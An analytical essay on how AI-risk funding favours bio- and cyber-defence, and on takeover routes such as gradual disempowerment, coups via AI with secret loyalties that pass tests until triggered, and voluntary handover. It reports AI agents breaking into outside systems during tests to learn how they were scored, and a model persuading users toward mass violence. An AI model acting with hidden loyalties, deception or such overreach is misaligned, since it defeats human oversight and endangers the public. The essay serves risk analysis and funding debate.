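OpenAI had already started a programme for vetted developers and government agencies to use GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model. The company calls this "defensive acceleration", close to Buterin's term, in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the partners include an American weapons laboratory that designs medical countermeasures and an international coalition that wants to develop vaccines within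 100 days. It adds that the programme extends OpenAI's business with the US government, which already included a $200 million pilot for the Defense Department.

Investors have also funded bio-defence. OpenAI led a $15 million first round for Red Queen Bio, a start-up that designs antibody drugs against dangerous germs and has since raised $36 million in total. Under30CEO's *Startup Funding News* attributes the company's appeal to a narrow technical problem with obvious buyers, governments and health systems. The column is business advice, not a study of investors, but it describes fundability well. Entrepreneur First's def/acc programme has the same constraint, because a start-up investor needs companies that will eventually have customers.

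Buterin's Balvi fund gives grants, so it doesn't need customers. It still leans towards bio-defence, more because of history than legibility. CryptoRelief began as a Covid relief fund for India, and Balvi's spending on vaccines and clean air continues that purpose.

### Grants from other funders

Coefficient Giving has funded AI safety work for about a decade. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) describes some of the grants its staff consider successful. The first examples are two benchmarks, Cybench and LAB-Bench, which evaluators use to test AI models for cyber and biological risks before release. The rest are more varied and include public data on AI progress, methods for controlling an AI that tries to subvert its safeguards, think-tank research on the security of chips and models, and courses that have trained more than 4,500 people.

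The list has no totals by threat. Its writers also wanted to attract other donors, so they had good reason to choose successes that are easy to explain, whether or not these were typical of the foundation's grants.

In the same article, Coefficient Giving offers a reason for underfunding institutional work that doesn't depend on vividness or measurement. It argues that money is "less fungible in policy work" because a group's donors affect how other people receive it. A conservative group benefits from donors whom conservatives recognise as their own, and a group that works on European policy benefits from European donors. Many organisations also want to avoid taking most of their income from one source. These concerns apply less to a company that makes air filters. A single large foundation may therefore be a poor funder of political work even when its staff take the threat seriously.

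Coefficient Giving estimates that donors gave about 20 times as much to reduce climate risks in 2023 ($9–15 billion) as to AI safety and security in 2024, which implies roughly $450–750 million for AI. OpenAI's Daybreak pledge is nominally larger than that year of charitable funding, so combining the two would make spending appear to strongly favour cyber-defence, mostly because of one company's discounts.

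A smaller funder supplies some of the best evidence against the charge. Founders Pledge advises entrepreneurs who have promised part of their wealth to charity. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) lists five grants, worth about $1.16 million together, and none goes mainly to bio-defence or cyber-defence:

- *FAR.AI*, a research group, received $500,000 for tests of whether AI models manipulate people. It had found that Google's Gemini model would try to talk users into endorsing mass violence, although it refused the same request when someone made it directly.
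- *Apart Research* received $200,000 to run similar tests for the EU AI Office, which enforces European rules on advanced models.
- *The EvalEval Coalition* received $63,000 for a public dashboard that makes test results comparable.
- *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, a British think tank, received $100,000 for polling and press work to defend the UK's AI safety institutions against waning political support.
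- *Future Matters* received $301,600 to coordinate about 130 organisations that work on AI policy and biosecurity.

Founders Pledge first discusses AI that breaks into networks and might help make bioweapons, but then argues for testing "the right risks, not just the obvious ones". So at least one funder has noticed the streetlight effect and tried to correct for it.

The correction was only partial. About 60% of the money pays for manipulation tests, which produce scores and had a regulator's deadline of August 2026. The grants fit a preference for measurable threats quite well, but are hard to explain as a preference for vivid ones. The fund that made them also covers other catastrophic risks, so any biosecurity grants would probably appear under another heading.

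Founders Pledge's *Building global resilience to AI risks* explains a further grant of $156,770 to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, to study how the US government could detect and respond to dangerous AI. Founders Pledge considers resilience more neglected than preventing the release of dangerous AI, and probably more tractable. Competition between companies and countries makes prevention harder, while crisis managers already have methods others can build on.

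Besides protections against germs and hackers, its suggested defences include ways to shut an AI system down quickly, rules to keep AI out of nuclear command, and training to help important officials resist bribery, blackmail and manipulation. Most of them assume a dangerous AI system that people will want to resist. Apart from keeping AI out of a few critical systems, they would do little about a ministry that willingly hands its ordinary work to AI.

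### What researchers recommend

Researchers also influence the choice of defences by listing what they think others should build. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, divides the dangers of advanced AI into misuse, misalignment (an AI that knowingly acts against its developers' intentions), mistakes and *structural risks*. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, even if no single one is at fault, and would include gradual disempowerment. The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment, and its example of hardening society's defences is using AI to patch critical infrastructure quickly.

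More than 100 contributors from 13 countries drew up the 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). It made "societal resilience" one of its four main themes because misuse and accidents had kept growing despite attempts to prevent them. Against cyberattacks, it recommends AI tools that favour defenders, faster patching and shared reports of serious incidents. Against biological and chemical weapons, it recommends measuring how much AI helps an attacker, filtering dangerous material out of training data, and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

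These two subjects come first in their list of policy areas, but it also includes sexual images of children, mental health, the reliability of AI agents and loss of control. On sexual images of children, the contributors write that the science is fairly mature and that the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards. So researchers can recognise an institutional obstacle even when writing about technology.

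Both documents were meant to cover technical research, and engineers asked to list such research will mostly list things that engineers can build. The documents' recommendations could still skew funding toward such things. Bengio and colleagues hope that the Consensus will inform research funding, but a funder who used it as a guide to all possible defences would be starting from a list that technical specialists wrote to cover only technical research.

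### Money for work, communities and democracy

The OpenAI Foundation's resilience figures leave out some of its most relevant spending. Zaremba writes in a footnote that AI's economic effects belong to the broader resilience agenda, but that the Foundation is developing a separate programme for them because the economic transition is so large. This programme, Jobs and Economic Futures, is to receive part of the at least $1 billion that the Foundation has promised to invest over a year. People's loss of economic importance is part of gradual disempowerment, so anyone who looks only at the four resilience areas will miss spending relevant to that threat.

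The OpenAI Foundation also awarded $40.5 million to 208 community organisations in December 2025 through its People-First AI Fund (OpenAI Foundation, *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, 2026), and later added $9.5 million. Its tax filing shows about $41 million in grants for all of 2025, so nearly all of that year's giving apparently went to community groups.

A second round followed in October 2026, with $50 million for 163 non-profits that provide local services, arts or journalism. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) gives examples such as Honolulu Civil Beat, a newsroom that uses AI to make Hawaii's legislative records easier to search. The grants are unrestricted, and some recipients are only beginning to ask what AI could do for them. These terms suggest that the foundation doesn't always insist on milestones and measurable results.

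Two weeks later the Rockefeller Foundation (2026) and the OpenAI Foundation announced $50 million to improve city services with AI. Citizen participation is one of the four areas covered, but Semana's *Rockefeller y OpenAI anuncian una alianza de US$50 millones* (2026) reports that projects on voting and elections are ineligible. The exclusion may be a sign that funders avoid politics, but it may also be legal caution, since American charities can't take part in election campaigns.

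These grants weaken the claim that money goes only to defending against attacks, but most of them don't defend against institutional threats. They are mainly meant to help charities, newsrooms and city governments use AI well. A searchable archive of a legislature's records helps voters hold politicians to account, but a city that comes to rely on AI might become harder for its residents to influence.

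Some funders have offered smaller sums for work aimed more directly at democracy and concentrated power. In 2023, OpenAI offered ten $100,000 grants for experiments in letting the public decide what rules AI should follow. In 2024, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, offered up to $4 million for projects to reduce AI-driven concentration of power.

| Purpose | Funder and amount | Form |
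|---|---|---|
| Cyber-defence | OpenAI, $1 billion | Subsidised access, training and support |
| Biosecurity | OpenAI and Anthropic, up to £200 million | Credits and model access |
| Biosecurity | UK government, £100 million | Public money for a laboratory |
| Biosecurity | OpenAI and other investors, $15 million | First investment in Red Queen Bio |
| Bio, cyber, model safety and young people | OpenAI Foundation, over $130 million | Grants, with no division by area |
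| Local services, arts and journalism | OpenAI Foundation, $100 million over two rounds | Grants, mostly unrestricted |
| City services | Rockefeller Foundation and OpenAI Foundation, $50 million | Grants |
| Concentration of power | Future of Life Institute, up to $4 million | Grants |
| Public decisions about AI's rules | OpenAI, $1 million | Grants |
| Tests for manipulation | Founders Pledge, $700,000 | Grants |
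| AI policy and regulators | Founders Pledge, about $560,000 | Grants |

These announcements are far from a complete account, and some may overlap or change before anyone pays. Bio-defence and cyber-defence lead by a wide margin if computing credits are counted at face value. Without the credits, their lead shrinks to the UK laboratory, one investment and an unknown share of the OpenAI Foundation's $130 million. Direct work on concentrated power receives little with or without the credits.

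### Other reasons for the lean towards attacks

Funders are biased if they give money to defend against a threat because it is easy to explain, when that money would have done more good elsewhere. A list of grants can't show this bias, because funders with quite different motives could make almost the same grants.

Attacks may simply be more urgent. Bengio and colleagues report that new AI capabilities have raised the number of weaknesses people find in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Coefficient Giving cites a survey in which experts and skilled forecasters estimated that an AI matching top virologists on certain troubleshooting tests would multiply the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic by five. Within months, leading models had reached some of those capabilities. OpenAI made its Daybreak pledge less than two months after its own agents broke into the AI platform Hugging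 Face, and a week after it joined more than 100 companies in warning that defenders were running out of time. Given this evidence, a donor could choose cyber-defence first without being swayed by how vivid the threat is.

Funders who prioritize a threat because it is urgent, rather than out of bias, should adjust when the evidence of danger weakens. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit to beginners from AI, but the result was too uncertain to justify more than a modest change of plan. A funder who follows the evidence should still have moved some attention from beginners to trained attackers or to another threat, while one who responds mainly to the picture of a plague would have carried on as before. Funders could make their reasoning easy to check by publishing what they believed about each threat before and after such a study.

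Commercial interest better explains the free and discounted software. Daybreak and Rosalind put OpenAI's products into utilities and government agencies, and let the company show that it is addressing dangers its own models increase. The same interest may influence the Foundation, whose wealth is almost entirely its stake in the company. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the 130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge* reports that more than 60 organisations have joined Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition that wants the Foundation's charitable assets to serve the public. However, recipients of the People-First and city grants can choose any company's AI, so the Foundation isn't simply buying customers for OpenAI.

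Funders' choices about projects that would limit the power of AI companies could help distinguish commercial interest from a preference for legibility. Some of these projects are legible, such as an outside audit of who can give secret instructions to a company's most powerful model, which could have a budget, a deadline and a published result. If independent foundations pay for such audits while charities tied to AI companies avoid them, commercial interest is probably responsible. If both avoid them, commercial interest can't be the whole explanation.

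Funders also tend to support what their staff understand. According to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*, the Foundation hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving, where he had overseen more than $500 million in science and health funding, to run its life-science grants. But the Foundation had made health a priority in October 2025, five months before it announced his appointment, so in this case it seems to have chosen the field first and then hired the expert. Expertise probably has more effect on which projects a funder finds within a field than on which field it chooses. A foundation could test this by hiring people who know how governments and courts work, without changing its rules for judging applications. If the new staff soon find institutional projects that pass those rules, the foundation had lacked expertise. If they bring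 good projects and the rules keep rejecting them, the critics have a stronger case.

Cost also distorts the comparison, because laboratories and hardware are expensive. The UK government is spending £100 million on one laboratory, while $100,000 from Founders Pledge helps pay for a think tank's polling and press work. That ratio of more than a thousand to one reflects the price of laboratories as well as funders' views of the two threats. Counting the people who work on each threat would correct for some of this, but it would help more to know whether the next good proposal in each field would get funded. If funders already pay for every promising institutional project, that work could receive very little and still have enough.

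Foundations could also test for bias directly by writing two versions of the same proposal, one with milestones and numerical targets and one explaining why nobody can set them yet, and giving each to different reviewers. If the version with numbers consistently scored higher, legibility would be affecting the decision, although reviewers might argue that applicants who set targets tend to be more competent.

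Work on manipulation is already a rougher version of this experiment. Researchers have learned to measure manipulation, and funding for tests has followed. But the measurements made the threat more legible and also gave people new reasons to worry about it, so either could have attracted the funding. Bias would be much easier to recognise if somebody developed a good measure of a threat and found the threat smaller than people had feared, and funders then started spending more on it.

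## Routes to AI takeover that need no attack

Funders who concentrate on pandemics and hacking are mistaken only if the threats they neglect are likely enough to matter. Three of those threats have been described in detail: gradual disempowerment, AI-enabled power grabs and *voluntary handover*, in which people choose to delegate decisions to AI and later find they can't reclaim them. Buterin's map of takeover routes mostly omits these three threats. None of them has happened, so the case for each depends on how plausible its steps are.

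### Gradual disempowerment

Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to people steering these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but more to the fact that none of the systems has ever been able to run without people. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

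In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to workers for over a century. Firms sell coffee because people who like coffee have wages to spend on it. If AI did the work, most of that money would stop going to workers, and their tastes would have less effect on what firms make. Firms would have strong reasons to switch to AI, because they can copy it cheaply, run it all night, and pay no minimum wage or social security contributions for it. People might also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, leaving employers with fewer skilled applicants and another reason to automate.

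This could end in two ways. In *relative disempowerment*, people live well on dividends or government payments but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and many people can't afford necessities even though official statistics show rapid growth.

Governments depend on people too, for taxes, soldiers and officials. A state has reason to build schools if it wants a productive workforce, and to extend political rights if it needs a motivated army. Kulveit and colleagues point to *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue, as a sign of what happens when this dependence weakens. Their rulers need less tax from the public and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, so they have less reason to listen to anyone else. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies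 would be in a similar position, and it could also have automated police that would never refuse an order. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to draft laws and explain them.

The comparison with oil is useful but far from conclusive. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a government can depend less on taxpayers for money and still answer to them. But Norway's rulers still need Norwegians to staff the ministries and the army, and AI might remove that need as well.

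The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so beliefs that ruined the communities holding them tended to die out too. That limit would weaken if AI systems produced and passed on much of the culture. Kulveit and colleagues give an example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot took on a moody, sometimes hostile character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models now slip into the same character with little prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could reproduce it easily.

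Using a healthy institution to rescue a failing one can create new problems. If the government taxes AI companies and shares the money out, citizens who live on those payments have still lost their leverage as taxpayers, and the state has gained leverage over them. If it protects people from harmful AI-made culture, it gains more control over what they read and believe. Giving voters more power over the government would make it more responsive, but also more exposed to whatever that culture has persuaded them of. Companies that profit from automation can also spend the profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades.

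This argument rests on mechanisms and historical parallels. Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI and power, disputes many of its steps in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* (2025), which he describes as rough notes from a couple of days' reading. He accepts that people will stop earning wages, but he argues that some of them will still own the capital. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners, who can have a very capable AI invest it for them. If AI systems do earn wages, those wages could stay low because more systems are easy to make, or governments could tax the wages at more than 50%. Rich humans would then remain the main customers for culture, so culture would still have to appeal to some humans.

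Davidson also can't see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose their power if they had truthful AI advisers. The advisers would warn them of what was coming, and they would have strong reasons to act. He concludes that the more convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either require AI that works against people's interests or leave a few people in power.

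Kulveit and colleagues anticipate the point about capital by citing Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who were in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. So owning a lot at the start of a rapid change doesn't guarantee keeping control. But the aristocrats lost out to other people, so the example fits Davidson's conclusion at least as well as theirs.

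For someone choosing between threats, Davidson's objection mostly moves probability from one institutional threat to another. It gives no reason to think pandemics or hacking more likely. If he is right, most people still lose their influence over society, and a small group of owners and officials ends up in charge. He notes that this could happen without anyone setting out to seize power.

His stronger argument is that people would correct the drift, because a slow problem leaves time to study it and by then there would be powerful AI to help. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, doubts that good advice would be enough. In an interview with Robert Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, he argued that ordinary competition produces a race to the bottom even if everyone's AI is perfectly aligned with its user. A minister might hear from her AI that automating the tax office will weaken the public's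 influence over government, agree, and do it anyway because a rival country already has.

Davidson tries to make the best case against his own view and finds it more convincing than he expected. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies and several competing blocs of countries. People who hand more over to AI get ahead, then adopt beliefs that justify this, such as the belief that an AI's own projects are as worthwhile as anyone's. Most people come to prefer an AI that plays down the danger, and companies sell them one. Truthful advisers still exist, but too few people want to listen.

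*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises another problem with gradual scenarios, which tend to assume that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose their influence. That is a large assumption, because people who lose their jobs keep their votes for some time, and mass unemployment could bring down governments long before all workers became dispensable. Such a crisis might stop the process, or it might give a government an excuse to automate faster. No historical parallel is close enough to show which is more likely.

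### AI-enabled power grabs

Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers, officials and a workforce who are willing to cooperate. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI would remove this need, because a leader could replace each of these people with a system that obeys him. They describe three ways to get there:

- *Singular loyalty* is open obedience to one person. A president might insist that military robots follow his orders, since he is commander-in-chief. If the designers train them to obey both the law and the president without settling which comes first, some robots will carry out an illegal order.
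- *Secret loyalty* is hidden obedience. The head of an AI company replaces his researchers with AI systems that obey him, and tells them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation. That generation passes it on to its successors. The army eventually buys systems built this way, which pass every test until he tells them to act.
- *Exclusive access* means that a few people have much better AI than everyone else. They could use it to plan a takeover, find gaps in a constitution, design weapons or break into an army's machines.

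The plotters wouldn't need the whole army. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that managed to keep the other units from intervening.

Some of these power grabs are also attacks because they involve a hostile act, such as hacking military robots or secretly building a private force. Others would look lawful almost to the end. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president replaces civil servants with AI that puts his directives first and barely checks whether they are legal. Officials resign and the press protests, but the courts allow the replacement.

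Alignment protects less against people using AI to seize power than against gradual disempowerment, because an AI that faithfully does what its owner wants is what a plotter needs. Forethought expects the danger to exist whether or not researchers learn to align AI, though a plotter's misaligned AI might later seize power for itself.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar raise several objections to their own argument. All three ways need AI far more capable than any that existed in April 2025, and open or secret loyalty matters most once AI works inside armies and governments. Lawmakers and the public would press for military AI to obey the law, and armies would test it before using it. Methods for detecting secret loyalties will improve. In April 2025, anyone who tried to put such a loyalty into a well-known model would have struggled to hide it from colleagues.

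One reply is that a war or other emergency could rush the testing, and that it may be hard to say what an AI should do when two authorities disagree about the law. Many generals would dislike a machine that sometimes refuses orders, but machines that always obey make this kind of coup possible.

Ordinary politics is a fairly good defence against a president who openly demands personally loyal robots, because the legislature can refuse to fund them. It is a poor defence against secret loyalties, since legislators would believe the machines obeyed the law. Competition between AI companies would help more against secret loyalties, because auditors could use one company's AI to examine another's. That protection weakens if one company or government gets far ahead.

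Coups are rare in established democracies. Forethought attributes this to soldiers' loyalty to democratic institutions and to each soldier's expectation that the others will be loyal too. If that explanation is right, the rarity of past coups, which would normally justify a low estimate of the risk, is weak evidence about an army of machines.

### Voluntary handover

The idea that people might lose control gradually is older than either of these accounts. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described it in *What failure looks like* (2019) as an alternative to a sudden takeover by a malicious machine, which he thought was probably the wrong picture. His account begins with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are hard to measure.

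A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages and see which one works. Helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice is much harder, since no quick test shows whether the help was good. Machine learning is powerful because it tries enormous numbers of strategies and keeps those that score well, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between our ability to pursue goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Police might at first reduce reported crime through real improvements, and later by hiding their failures and suppressing complaints. For a while people would notice such problems and correct the measures, but eventually this would become too complicated for them and they would hand it to AI as well.

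Competition pushes companies to keep delegating decisions to AI. Kulveit and colleagues quote Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's account of how companies could form a "production web". In their scenario, a company automates its decisions to act faster. It then prefers to trade with other automated companies because they can close a deal at once, and firms that wait for human managers lose business. Eventually, the automated companies mostly supply each other and have no commercial reason to look after people.

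Reversing this would be hard at every stage. A company that wanted its human managers back would need people who understood the work, but nobody would have trained them, and competitors would take its customers while it looked. Countries face the same problem. Christiano expects any state that slows automation to fall behind economically and militarily. He imagines a military leader issuing an order that has no effect, then trying to regain control through other automated systems that might not respond either.

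Christiano also describes a more violent ending. Training might produce some AI systems that seek influence for its own sake, and these would behave well as long as doing so gained them more influence. They would have less reason to cooperate once society depended on them so heavily that it couldn't recover if many failed together. He thinks the breakdown would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. In this scenario, years of peacefully handing control to AI systems would have made a later attack decisive.

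Delegating decisions to AI might be a good thing. Davidson argues in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* that people are selfish and often incompetent, and that refusing to hand decisions to a well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. Handover is therefore dangerous only if the AI pursues something other than what people want, or if they can't correct it afterwards. Christiano would accept much of this, since he presents his two scenarios as the most important problems if people fail to make AI try to do what its users intend. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* is much more pessimistic, treating handover as the baseline outcome even if each AI is aligned with its own user, because people would keep granting AI more power "in a vicious cycle".

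Much of this disagreement is about how hard people will have to compete. Davidson observes that only a few companies and countries lead in AI, and that they will deal with each other many times. Game theorists call this an *iterated prisoner's dilemma*. Each side would do better by cheating if there were only one round, but cooperation can last over many rounds because each side knows the other can retaliate. Governments can also regulate companies, and AI could help rivals check that they are all keeping their agreements. Davidson asks for a concrete case in which the leaders of America, China and the main AI companies would let themselves lose power when they could coordinate, and he doesn't find one in Kulveit and colleagues' account.

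The pressure to hand decisions to AI is also likely to vary a lot between sectors. A trading firm that holds a meeting before each trade will lose to one that doesn't, but a water company that makes decisions just as slowly will probably keep its customers because they have no other supplier. Handover seems most likely in finance, in war and among AI companies, which have unusual influence over everything else.

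### How likely is each route?

In August 2020, before chatbots such as ChatGPT existed, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett tried to measure what specialists thought. For their *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), they wrote to 135 people at leading organisations in AI safety and governance, along with some independent researchers, and 75 replied. They asked each person to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparable permanent loss, and to divide the probability among several explanations:

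- a single hostile AI quickly becomes powerful enough to dominate the world
- many AI systems seek influence, then fail catastrophically once they are capable enough
- AI pursues easily measured goals, and people permanently lose some influence over the future
- developments in AI lead to a catastrophic war between humans
- someone deliberately misuses AI
- something else happens

The median answer for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%. "Something else" had the highest median, at 20%. Individual answers varied widely. Every scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent, and 96% of respondents gave at least one scenario 10% or less. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, where 0 meant that they had answered at random.

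These results weakly support critics of current funding. The third scenario is close to voluntary handover, and respondents considered it about as likely as deliberate misuse, which would include an engineered pandemic. However, the figures can't be converted into odds for each takeover route, because the survey had no separate category for power grabs or gradual disempowerment, and the hostile AI in the first scenario could use a pathogen, a hack or neither.

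More recent estimates are no easier to compare. Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result. He placed 40 of those 50 percentage points between 2030 and 2040. Davidson guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI is "10X less likely" than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. The two are estimating different events, since only Davidson assumes that alignment has been solved. Each is also most worried about a danger he has studied at length, Critch about industrial automation and Davidson about coups.

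Well-known estimates of the total risk don't separate the routes. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 50% chance of catastrophe and Anthropic head Dario Amodei's estimate of 10–25%, which includes deliberate misuse. Larger surveys have the same fault. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher who took part in a survey by the research group AI Impacts, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the group asked about human extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen.

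In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rate four dangers under four possible futures, using words rather than numbers. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development. If private companies continue with little regulation, they rate the risk of misuse as high and the risk of a bad *lock-in*, such as lasting worldwide dictatorship, as medium. If the US government takes over development in a national project, misuse falls to low and lock-in rises to high. These are only two people's judgements, but they show, as the single figures do not, that ranking a pandemic against a power grab requires a guess about who will control the most powerful AI.

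Whether an attack leads to takeover also depends on what happens afterwards. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that even an unprecedented disaster wouldn't automatically kill everyone, because people live far apart and can adapt. Such a disaster wouldn't automatically give AI control either. A plague could kill a billion people and leave AI no closer to running society, unless AI also had some way to command the survivors and keep the power stations working. A handover starts with AI already doing those jobs. An attack is therefore a less direct route to takeover than its vividness suggests, though a plague that deadly would justify a great deal of prevention regardless of who ruled afterwards.

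All these estimates are weak, partly because the routes overlap. Schuett conceded to a reader that the survey's scenarios weren't mutually exclusive, and said people should treat the results only as "signposts". A comment on the LessWrong version of *AI-Enabled Coups* describes one overlap. Someone attempting a coup has to trust AI to carry it out and will have few human helpers to keep it in check, so misaligned AI could easily take the power for itself. A forecaster could count that as a power grab or an AI takeover. A pandemic might likewise lead a government to install loyal AI under emergency powers, so the same disaster would be part of two routes.

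The respondents are also a self-selected group. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* makes this criticism of earlier surveys, whose least speculative recipients may have thought the subject silly and not replied. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett had a similar problem with their choice of recipients, since most people who work for AI safety organisations already believe the danger is real. That would probably inflate an estimate of total risk more than it would favour one route over another. But the comparison between routes has a separate bias, because researchers had discussed a sudden takeover by a single AI for years, while most of the other scenarios had become prominent only in the four years before the survey.

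The most basic problem is that no AI takeover has ever happened, so researchers can't estimate the risk from past cases the way an insurer estimates next year's house fires from last year's. They can count coups, epidemics and break-ins, but those records come from a world where humans do nearly all the work, and every route here begins with AI taking on more of that work.

The evidence doesn't show that the legible threats make up only a small part of the total risk, but the specialists who were willing to give numbers did not, as a group, attribute most of that risk to pandemics and hacking.

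### What the break-ins of 2026 change

People have seen parts of the cyber route happen, unlike the other routes. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026 during a test of their hacking skills. Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered several outside organisations' systems during misconfigured tests. Nobody had told the agents to attack these targets.

A donor who hears about this will find a cyber takeover much easier to picture, but how much more likely she should consider it depends on what she expected beforehand. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that she had given a 2% chance to an eventual takeover through hacking. She thought break-ins like these had a 90% chance of happening by now if such a takeover was coming, and a 45% chance if it wasn't. By Bayes' theorem, her estimate should then double to about 4%. If she had put the second figure at 80%, because she expected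 agents to misbehave in tests anyway, her estimate should rise only to about 2.2%. The less a donor expected AI agents to attack outside systems without instructions, the more she should change her mind.

Each further break-in of the same kind should raise a funder's estimate of the risk by less, since the first already showed that it could happen. A funder whose estimate jumps again with every new headline is probably reacting to how vivid the story is.

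The break-ins are strong evidence for only part of the route. They show that agents can get into real systems and will sometimes go beyond their task to do so, but not that agents could keep what they had taken while engineers tried to shut them down, or turn access to a company's computers into control of a country. The agents' apparent aim also matters. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face case and thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored.

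Agents that attack a company to learn how they are scored are pursuing an easily measured goal in a way nobody wanted, which is close to what Christiano feared from society as a whole. Funders should therefore count the break-ins as a reason for concern about handing important decisions to such systems, as well as a reason to support cyber-defence. But the break-ins also gave people a clear reason to react. OpenAI paused some of its training afterwards, which supports Davidson's view that companies can slow down when they see a problem. Christiano was less hopeful about relying on such moments. He warned that people who handle small failures well may get no medium-sized failure to alert them before a large one.

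A funder can also go wrong by dividing her concern among the routes as shares of 100%. Raising the share for hacking then lowers the share for power grabs, even though she has learned nothing that makes a power grab less likely.

The lack of similar incidents on the institutional side is also weak evidence against these threats so far. A model with a well-hidden loyalty would look like any other model, and a government could slowly lose interest in its citizens without any single incident to report. But critics can't rely on this argument indefinitely, because a threat is impossible to assess if no observation could count against it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring several things, including labour's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes. Their theory would look much weaker if AI took over a large part of the work and governments still answered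 to voters as they do now.

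## Whether pandemic and cyber defences help on the other routes

A funder who can't rank the takeover routes might still choose well if a defence against one also helped against others. Air filters could take away one of an AI's best weapons, or prevent the kind of emergency in which governments give up power, though they can't stop a ministry from handing its work to AI. But they could achieve much less than their designers hope if the people meant to install them already trust the wrong AI. The value of bio-defence and cyber-defence therefore depends partly on what happens to institutions.

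### Buterin's case for partial defence

In April 2025, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how superhuman AI might arrive within a few years. In its darker ending, an AI called Consensus-1 comes to control the world. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen germs that spread quietly. Once they have infected almost everyone, it triggers them with a chemical spray, and drones kill the survivors.

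In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objected that the leading AI in this story becomes enormously powerful while everyone else's defences barely improve. The story has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and Buterin thinks that in such a world the second-strongest AI could easily fit the world's buildings with sensors, lamps and filters before the attack.

Epidemiologists measure how contagious a disease is by its *basic reproduction number*, or R0, the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak dies out if people can push that number below 1. Buterin guesses that better air would cut transmission by a factor of 4, tests with immediate results, so that people know to quarantine, by 3, and even a crude boost to the immune system of the airways by 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18, within his overall range of "10-20x". He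 says this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles.

For measles, that is true only near the top of his range. Epidemiologists usually put its R0 between 12 and 18. Dividing by 18 brings even the highest figure down to 1, but dividing by 10 leaves R0 between 1.2 and 1.8, so the disease keeps spreading among people who aren't immune.

The multiplication also assumes that each measure works everywhere. If only half of transmission happens in places with better air, transmission falls to 0.5 + 0.5/4, or 62.5%, which is a 1.6-fold cut instead of a 4-fold one. The three measures together then cut transmission about 7-fold instead of 18-fold. That would still end an outbreak of ordinary flu, but an AI designing a new germ could account for the filters and aim for something much more contagious than flu.

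Buterin relies on early warning to defend against a new germ. The usual PCR tests can find only genetic sequences that their designers already know, so he wants monitors that can pick up unfamiliar ones in the environment. He doubts that a germ could infect the whole world unnoticed if there were enough of these monitors. He admits that his arguments don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or *mirror life* (organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise). He thinks neither could deliver the sudden, complete victory that Consensus-1 wins in the story.

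He argues that a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already had a powerful position, because an attack would put that position at risk. He doesn't claim that people would win a biological war against a superintelligence. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the AI values complete control at 100, its present position at 80 and a failed attack at 0. It should attack only if its chance of success is above 80%. Defences that lowered this chance from 99% to 70% would deter the attack, even though they would probably fail if the AI went ahead. A donor who asked only whether filters could defeat the attack would undervalue them.

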